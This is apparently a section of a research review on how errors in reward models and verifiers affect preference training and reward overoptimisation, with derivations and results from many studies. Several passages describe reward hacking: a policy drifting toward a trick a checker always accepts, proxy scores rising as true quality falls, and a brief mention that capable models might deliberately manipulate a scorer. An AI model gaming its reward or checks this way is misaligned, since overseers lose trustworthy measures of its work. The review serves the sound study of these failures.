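Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anyprefer* that when a policy judges its own answers, training amplifies the biases shared by policy and judge, because both have the same weights. For text tasks, they use GPT-4o as the judge instead. It can search the web and consult a separate reward model before it picks the best and worst of five answers. They report an average improvement of 18.55% on five text datasets. However, their method also rewrites the prompts of both models when a pair looks poor,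 so this figure does not show how much the outside judge contributed.

### Wrong labels in open-ended tasks

Measuring the effect of wrong labels requires knowing the correct ones. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They used it to label pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter policy, then reversed some of the labels before training the policy with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing conversations helpfully. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four random pairs, so they did not filter out errors by selecting only the highest- and lowest-scored answers.

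Gao and colleagues reversed labels in three ways: with the same probability for every pair, more often for pairs of similar quality, or by adding normally distributed noise to the scores. The last method applies the Gaussian example, so it can be used to check the arcsine formula. Under that formula, raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 25% takes 3.08 times as much noise. In their experiments, it took 3.07 times as much for the summaries and 3.13 times as much for the conversations.

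The win rate was how often the large reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting policy's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong and fell below 50% when they were completely random, so the threshold in this experiment is close to the point where the labels contain no information.

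The three ways of reversing labels did similar harm at any given error rate. None of them favoured a feature such as length, so the kind of error may still matter in general.

Gao and colleagues also collected error rates from earlier work, in which reward models disagreed with the reference labels on 21% to 37% of pairs, depending on the dataset. This range includes the rates at which extra errors start to do substantial harm. Pairs made from the best and worst of several answers should have fewer wrong labels if the errors are mostly random.

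Removing doubtful pairs improved training when errors were more common among answers of similar quality, but not when every label had the same chance of being wrong. The filter dropped all pairs in which the better answer had an estimated probability of less than 80% of being preferred, which discarded more than half the data. These estimates came from the reward model that defined which answer was truly better, which a developer would not have. Stronger regularisation, with a larger β or more dropout, did not reduce the damage from the errors.

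The models are small and old by current standards. The same reward model defined the correct labels and determined the win rate, so the experiment measures how well a policy learns that reward model's preferences from a noisy version of its labels.

### Wrong rewards in checkable tasks

Recent work on noisy scores mostly concerns tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known result or code with unit tests. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each answer gets a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward for the group of answers to the same prompt, as Kuba and colleagues do, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

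Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for this setting. It depends on the difference between two rates:

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, their model predicts that it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

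where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. With J above zero, p falls towards zero, however noisy the checker is. Noise makes learning slower (training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5) but does not change where it ends. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

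This threshold is lenient. A checker that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would be good enough, given enough time. But the policy must produce a correct answer at least occasionally, and all wrong answers must be equally likely to be accepted, which is doubtful.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.8. If the accepted wrong answers all use one trick that always works, the trick is rewarded more reliably than a correct answer, so the policy will drift towards it. Eventually nearly all the policy's wrong answers use the trick, the checker accepts them, and J falls to about −0.1. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but their equation then gives only the direction of change at each moment.

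Training also has a limited budget, so slower learning produces a worse final model. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured this loss on short Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and evaluated it on another 90 with error-free tests. During training, they reversed all the test results for each group of answers with a certain probability.

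Training with correct results gave an average score of 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 40% and above, the score dropped sharply. The estimates are imprecise (at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), and Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold. In a small test with multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 54% before training to about 60% in single runs with 0%, 5% and 30% noise.

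Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns the group's push on the policy around exactly, so with a reversal probability q the average push is 1 − 2q times the correct one. At 30% noise, 40% of the push remains, still in the right direction. Errors that strike single answers disturb the ranking within the group, and they did more damage at the same rate:

| Source of the reward during training | Best score of Qwen3 8B |
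|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| 10% noise: all results in a group reversed | 0.891 |
| 10% noise: one test reversed for the whole group | 0.893 |
| 10% noise: all tests of single answers reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% noise: single test results reversed | 0.854 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters as judge | 0.871 |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters as judge | 0.704 |

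Most rows come from one or two runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two judges is large. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted many more wrong ones. With the smaller judge, the policy's real performance peaked early and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, which is the pattern of overoptimisation.

In the controlled conditions, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, so a problem with a reversed reward would probably get a correct one later. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors that stay the same by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer key was wrong. Earlier studies had found that even an entirely wrong key did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least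 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that data were correct. They removed these, which left 12,769 problems.

Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracies 8.5% to 10.0% lower than training on a correct key, and was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise. With 10% of the key wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower, and the gap grew steadily with the share of errors.

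The wrong answers in the key came from the untrained model, so the policy already tended to give them. As a result, its rewards were 149% higher on average than with the correct key, and training reinforced its existing mistakes. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would presumably have the same effect, which supports Zhou and colleagues' concern.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset in which a model must turn a question into a database query. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

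Statistical correction works when the errors are random and their rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this on mathematics problems, with 10% of wrong answers passing and 20% of correct ones failing. One of its two corrections replaces a reward R with (R − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), so a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Models trained with the corrected rewards did better than those trained with the noisy ones and came close to those trained with error-free rewards. But when Zhu and Kang tried the other correction on errors tied to particular questions, it gave no consistent benefit, even though they supplied the true error rates for the mathematics problems.

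In these experiments, the threshold for random errors was somewhere between 30% and 50%, depending on the training budget, and persistent errors showed no threshold. Zhu and Kang do not settle whether open-ended tasks are equally sensitive. A fixed reward model scores a given kind of answer the same way each time, so its errors are probably closer to a wrong answer key than to reversals that are randomly redrawn each time.

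### Can a policy become better than its scorer?

A policy can end up more reliable than the labels it learned from if random errors in those labels cancel out. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs one answer contains the correct explanation and the other does not, and that 75% of the scorer's labels are right. The labels then favour the correct explanation in 750 pairs and the other answer in 250. If the policy treats all these pairs alike, the DPO loss is lowest when the implied preference for the correct explanation is 75%. At that point, the odds of the correct explanation have grown by a factor of 3^(1/β), or about 59,000 when β = 0.1, so the policy would give it almost every time.

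The scorer also has an easier task than the policy because it can rank answers it could not write, as PairRM shows. This advantage varies with the subject. Running a program takes less skill than writing it, but recognizing that the tip about the freezer is false takes the same knowledge as giving the right one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labeled its training data. The strong models in its experiments regularly did so. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when an extra loss term let it rely on its own confident predictions. The effect was much weaker when the strong model learned human preferences between chatbot answers, which is the task closest to the subject of this report.

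Weak supervision of this kind mainly brings out abilities that the strong model already has, and it works only as long as that model does not copy the supervisor's mistakes. Zhu and Kang's results show this limit. The wrong answers in their experiments came from the policy itself, so it could easily reproduce them, and training on them left it worse than training on correct answers would have.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and proposes that a policy can learn from a pair even when both answers are worse than its own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. This is plausible for DPO because its loss depends on the contrast between the two answers. In the bread example, pairing B with D would still teach a policy to explain why bread goes stale rather than deny that it does, even though B gives the wrong cause.

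The experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a weaker model. The resulting policy scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data contained much better answers from strong models. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supplied the chosen answers, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 5.5 points, even though that model is worse at these problems than the policy trained on its answers.

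So the quality of the answers in the pairs did not cap the gains. The result is weaker evidence about scoring errors, because the labels came from assuming that the stronger of two models writes the better answer. Over a whole dataset, that is almost always true on average. A reward model that compares five answers from the same policy has to judge smaller differences and can't rely on that assumption.

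Xiang and colleagues tested self-generated preference pairs on a Llama 3 model that had a length-controlled win rate of 20.6%. Training on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs raised the win rate to 22.0%, while training on pairs the model had written itself under good and bad principles raised it to 29.5%. Their full method reached 35.0%, but with outside help, because a much larger model wrote the principles.

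In all these cases, the outside signal was right more often than not about which response was better, and its mistakes formed no pattern that the policy could learn. When a reward model meets both conditions, its accuracy affects how fast the policy learns more than how well it finally performs. If the reward model favours a particular kind of wrong answer, however, the policy has no other way to learn that such answers are wrong.

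### Large or small margins

In the Gaussian example, a large score gap makes the label more likely to be correct, which suggests training only on pairs with large gaps. Others have recommended pairs with small gaps, but they measured a different gap. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two measures.

The explicit margin is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The implicit margin is the corresponding difference for the policy, where Huang and colleagues score each answer by β · log π(y | x)/|y|, its log-probability divided by its length and multiplied by β. A large explicit margin means that the reward model scores one answer clearly higher. A small implicit margin means that the policy does not yet favour either answer, so it can still learn from the pair. The two criteria often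 conflict for the same pair, and Huang and colleagues combine them by subtracting the implicit margin from the explicit one.

The selection method ignores the signs of both margins, and one mislabelled pair shows why. The reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's margin favored the correct answer by 5.5. With signs, the combined measure would be 11.7, nearly seven times the signed average, and the pair would have been among the first to enter the training data. Without signs, the measure is 0.7, below the unsigned average of 1.3. A filter based only on the reward model's margin would have kept the pair because that margin was large, even though it favored the wrong answer. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the selection ignored the signs.

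Huang and colleagues first used the combined measure to select 40% of an existing set of pairs, in which a reward model had labelled policies' answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Compared with a random 40%, this selection raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B-it. The combined measure also did better than either margin alone. In a larger experiment with Gemma, 30,000 selected pairs, including some from newly generated prompts, gave better results than about 60,000 unselected ones.

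They then tested the measures in self-play. The policy trained on pairs from 10,000 prompts plus another 10,000 pairs from one of three sources. They used both DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives the length-controlled win rates in percent:

| Additional 10,000 pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | 42.67 | 35.75 | 62.56 | 66.43 |
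| Generated prompts, largest explicit margins | 39.97 | 41.12 | 63.32 | 66.78 |
| Generated prompts, combined measure | 42.82 | 43.76 | 63.88 | 66.85 |

The combined measure ranks first in every column, but it gains much over unselected data only for Llama with SimPO. For Llama with DPO, selecting the pairs with the largest explicit margins was worse than not selecting. The first row differs in its prompts as well as its selection, so comparisons with it don't fully isolate the effect of selection.

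The combined measure's advantage over unselected data is larger in all four columns when win rates are not corrected for length. For Llama with DPO, the uncorrected rate rose by 3.3 points and the corrected rate by less than 0.2. Longer answers would explain this difference, and they would be expected if the reward model's large margins partly reflected length.

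## How far training against a fixed reward model can go

The pairs in the previous section came from the policy at the start of training. As training continues, the policy moves towards answers with higher proxy rewards, and the reward model's errors on those answers start to matter more than its average error. True reward may keep rising, but more slowly than with a perfect scorer (a slowdown). It may stop rising, however long training lasts (a ceiling). Or it may fall while the proxy reward still rises (a reversal, or overoptimisation). Different kinds of scoring error lead to these outcomes.

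### A bound on the loss

Suppose training can reach any policy within some limit, such as a maximum KL divergence. Let π_true be the policy within that limit that has the highest average true reward, and π_proxy the one with the highest average proxy reward. If V stands for average true reward and U for average proxy reward, maximising the proxy loses

V(π_true) − V(π_proxy) = [V(π_true) − U(π_true)] + [U(π_true) − U(π_proxy)] + [U(π_proxy) − V(π_proxy)]

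The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy within the limit has a higher proxy reward than π_proxy. So the loss is at most the sum of the scorer's mean absolute errors on the best policy's answers and on the trained policy's answers. In the bread example, underrating answer A would add to the first error, and overrating answer C would add to the second.

Developers usually know the scorer's error only on the starting policy's answers. Let e be the root-mean-square error there. For any other policy π, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

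mean absolute error under π ≤ √C · e

C is the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the answers that π gives. It equals 1 if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. (The mean error under π is the mean under π₀ of the error times π/π₀. The inequality splits this product into the root mean squares of its two factors, which are e and √C.)

For best-of-n, C is at most n, because an answer can win only if it is drawn, and the probability of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n times its starting probability. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and e = 0.1, the mean error can therefore reach 0.4 at n = 16 and 1, the full range of the rewards, at n = 100. If no two answers have the same score, C is exactly n²/(2n − 1), which lowers the limit at n = 16 to 0.29.

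This bound is a worst case, reached only if the errors are concentrated on the answers that the selection favours, in proportion to how much it favours them. In the previous section's Gaussian example, picking the best of five answers by score loses 0.34 standard deviations of quality, while the bound allows a loss of 3.3.

The bound also loosens quickly as the KL divergence grows. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the policy that solves the KL-regularised objective has C = exp(2 · KL). At a KL divergence of 4, the mean error could therefore be 55 times e, so a small error on the starting policy's answers doesn't guarantee a small error on the trained policy's answers.

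Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that a cleverer use of the same scores cannot, in general, avoid the loss. For any method that picks answers with the help of an imperfect reward model, they construct a task on which the method loses at least ¼ · √C · e, where C is now computed for the ideal policy. If all correct answers are equally good, this C is 1 divided by the fraction of the starting policy's answers that are correct. A policy that is right on 1% of attempts has √C = 10, and one that is right on 25% has √C = 2, so the weaker policy needs a scorer with one-fifth the error for the same guarantee.

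Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound its loss by

C/n + √n · e

More draws are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but they also bring in more answers with undeservedly high scores, which increases the second. At the best n, the loss is proportional to e^(2/3), so cutting the scorer's error to a thousandth cuts the loss only to a hundredth. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some tasks the loss does grow with √n, so more draws can make the result worse.

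Their own method multiplies an answer's starting probability by the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, and drops answers below the threshold. The weight grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in the KL-regularised solution, so a single overrated answer can't dominate as easily. The method's loss is within a constant factor of the minimum, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as more answers are drawn. According to earlier work they cite, the KL-regularised policy can miss this guarantee whatever the value of β.

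They tested both methods with the small open model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the starting policy, in percent, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on harder competition-style problems (MATH).

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, their method | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
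| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of method. The proposed method mainly prevents damage from the weakest reward model, and many of the other differences between the two methods are within the margin of error. Its threshold was also tuned for each case, which gave it an advantage.

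### An experiment with a known true reward

A bound gives the worst case, but finding out what usually happens requires measuring true reward while a policy is being optimised. With human judges, this would take an enormous number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of the humans, and most later studies of the subject copy its design.

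The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters, and its score counts as the true reward by definition. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores decided which answer in each pair was better. Gao and colleagues kept back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the results but had no further influence on the policy.

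They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of draws:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. With d = √KL, two simple formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

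reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and on the method, so values for one method can't be used for the other. Roughly, a describes how fast true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly scoring errors pull it down later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold at the very beginning of training.

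Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so

d = a/(2b) and R = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so

d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b · exp(a/b − 1)

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 and returns to zero at a KL of 16. Halving b to 0.125 doubles the peak to 2 and moves it to a KL of 16.

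| KL divergence | Draws (n) | True reward, b = 0.25 | True reward, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With six draws, the better reward model produces hardly more gain than the weaker one. With 147 draws, it produces 50% more, and its gain peaks at more draws than any developer would ever take. Whether scoring quality limits the gain therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises.

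The formula for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the peak from 1.4 to 5.0 and moves it from a KL of about 7 to about 400. Small errors in estimating b would therefore cause large errors in predicting the peak.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also give the answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So even the gold model, which serves as the true reward in this experiment, makes mistakes that a human judge would notice.

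### What moves the peak

The peak came later and was higher with larger proxies. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across sizes and only b fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies delayed the decline but did not measurably change the initial rate of improvement.

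More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially, so the proxies were limited by a lack of information rather than training time.

The policy's size had little effect on where the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only two sizes, though, and warn that far more capable models might deliberately manipulate a scorer, so these trends might not hold for them.

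The KL penalty did not help either. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the two methods can't be compared by KL. Their curves looked similar when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

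All these models belong to the GPT-3 family, so the proxies' errors may resemble those of the gold model more than they resemble human judgement. The design also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, which would be another source of overoptimisation with real human labels.

### Why random noise does not explain the decline

Random error is the obvious suspect, but it causes a slowdown and no reversal. In the Gaussian example, write X for the true reward and Z for the error, and let their variances differ. Among answers with a proxy reward of c, the average true reward is then

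E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the slope of a regression of X on X + Z, which is their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. It is how much the true reward rises for each additional point of proxy reward. If quality and error have equal variance, the slope is 1/2, so raising the proxy reward by 2 raises the true reward by 1. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the slope is 1/5.

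More noise makes the slope smaller but never negative, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher true reward on average. This kind of noise therefore doesn't limit how far training can go either.

Since their curves do decline, Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause. They think it is mainly that training moves the policy to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will score a very long answer highly even when the extra length no longer helps. They attribute most of the difference between the proxy's slope and a to noise, and b to these failures on unfamiliar answers.

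### Rare but enormous errors

The argument about noise assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, which makes very large ones less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

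Heavy-tailed error makes the KL penalty nearly useless. Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. One answer in a trillion then scores above 10,000. If the policy learns to give such answers to one prompt in a thousand, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02. A normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by at most 0.2 at that divergence.

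If the enormous scores come from scoring errors, the answers that receive them are no better than average, and the policy's other answers are unchanged. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward stays the same. This can happen even when the policy is almost identical to the starting policy by the measure meant to keep it safe.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. This extends Gao and colleagues' conclusion from normally distributed noise to other light-tailed noise.

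In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scores for 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found none that would raise the average score much: giving the best one on 1% of prompts would add less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. Still, heavy tails are probably not why ordinary reward models fail. A developer worried about them can cap the reward.

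Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from scoring errors that depend on an answer's quality. In one of their examples, true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean get scores with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, and all other answers are scored exactly right. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality, but answers that score above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, and those that score above 3 average only 0.34. Mediocre answers are so much more common than excellent ones that, among the highest scores, overrated mediocre answers outnumber excellent ones. Stricter selection therefore makes the result worse, even though the errors have no consistent direction that a policy could learn.

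### Errors among the best answers

If the policy ends up with the highest-scoring answers, errors there should do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this into a formula. They describe the quality of an answer by its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy assigns the same set of ranks but may give them to the wrong answers. If q(u) is the true rank of the answer to which the proxy gives rank u, the solution of the KL-regularised objective has an average win rate against the starting policy of

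win rate = ∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with u from 0 to 1

Because the weights are exponential, the top ranks dominate. With β = 0.1, the highest-ranked answer counts about 22,000 times as much as the lowest-ranked one. The KL divergence depends only on β, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same divergence.

Take two reward models that both separate the better half of the answers from the worse half without a mistake. Within the worse half, the first reward model ranks all answers in reverse order. The second does the same within the better half. Each puts a quarter of all random pairs in the wrong order, so both have a ranking accuracy of 75%. The formula gives these win rates:

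| KL divergence | Perfect reward model | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 95% | 55% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

A reward model's errors among bad answers barely reduce the gains from training, and the loss disappears with more training. Errors among good answers cause the gains to reverse until the result is 50%, which means training has produced no improvement. The model's average accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes.

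Zhang and colleagues also calculate how many of the best answers a reward model has to rank correctly. If it ranks the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the win rate approaches the optimum at moderate KL divergences. If it ranks the top 40% correctly, the win rate is close to the optimum at all KL divergences.

In practice, a policy seldom writes excellent answers, so a reward model trained on its output has few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore use answers from stronger models. Because a reward model could simply learn those models' style, they replace it with a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria written by GPT-4.1. A smaller model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They then give GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same prompt and have it refine the rubric to distinguish between them.

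They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On medical questions, training with the original rubrics gave a win rate of 21.7%. Refining the rubrics with a pair of good answers raised it to 22.4%, and with a pair of better ones to 26.5%. Using four pairs of excellent answers from a variety of models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, which might favour a policy trained on its criteria. But the score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, on a separate medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts.

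The experiment supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect it predicts, because the stronger models' answers also add outside knowledge. The results still suggest that improving a reward model helps most when it makes the scores of the best answers more accurate.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in policies trained with DPO, even though these policies never query a scorer during training.

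"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trains Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The paper tries each method with seven values of β and measures true reward by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

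Win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which shape is right.

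Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. The policy's accuracy on the preference pairs was also not a useful guide to when to stop training, because for DPO and SLiC it had little or no relation to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which depends only on the answers in the pairs and does not determine how probable other answers become. A dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible answers. In their simplest example, there are three possible answers and two contradictory pairs, one with A preferred to B and the other with B preferred to A. The loss is lowest if A and B remain equally probable. This is true of a policy that gives each of them half the time, but also of one that almost always gives the third answer, about which the data contain no information. In a small simulation with a single pair, all three methods moved a good deal of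 probability to sequences that were not in the data.

This kind of reversal can happen even when every label is correct. A better scorer would not prevent it, but stopping earlier or collecting new pairs might. The experiments used a fixed set of pairs written in advance. Self-generated pairs start out closer to what the policy would write, but they are also fixed within a round, and the policy can move away from them in the same way.

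### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the peak but had no formula for by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K the KL divergence that the policy may use, the gain in true reward is at most about

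σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p·M)))

σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. While K is smaller, a larger KL divergence can bring further gains. Once K exceeds log(p·M), the data impose a ceiling.

One half of the limit holds because a policy that moves by K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), as in the comparison with heavy tails above. The other half holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM. The best of N normal draws lies at most σ√(2 · log N) above the average. The limit holds however the developer trains the reward model. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward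 models that come within a constant factor of it.

The ceiling rises very slowly as data increases. If p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by 41%. The formula also suggests allowing a KL divergence of about log(p·M), which grows by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. Since nobody knows p in practice, this rule gives how much the allowance should grow but not its exact value.

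To test the formula, they repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

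Growth is therefore much slower than proportional, but its exact form is less certain. For the same proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fit clearly better. Part of the improvement may come from longer training and more varied prompts, because the experiment increased the data by adding prompts and trained in a single pass. With 600 comparisons per step, the smallest dataset gave the proxy only one training step.

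The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's. A real reward model generalises from comparisons between some answers to similar ones, which should raise the ceiling. It can also generalise wrongly, and such errors separate Gao and colleagues' reversal from the formula's ceiling. The ideal proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof gives each answer the average true reward that the data imply, so an answer with no data gets an average score. Maximising such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward, and the curve levels off. A trained reward model may instead give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, and training then moves the policy towards that answer.

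## Repeated rounds with the same reward model

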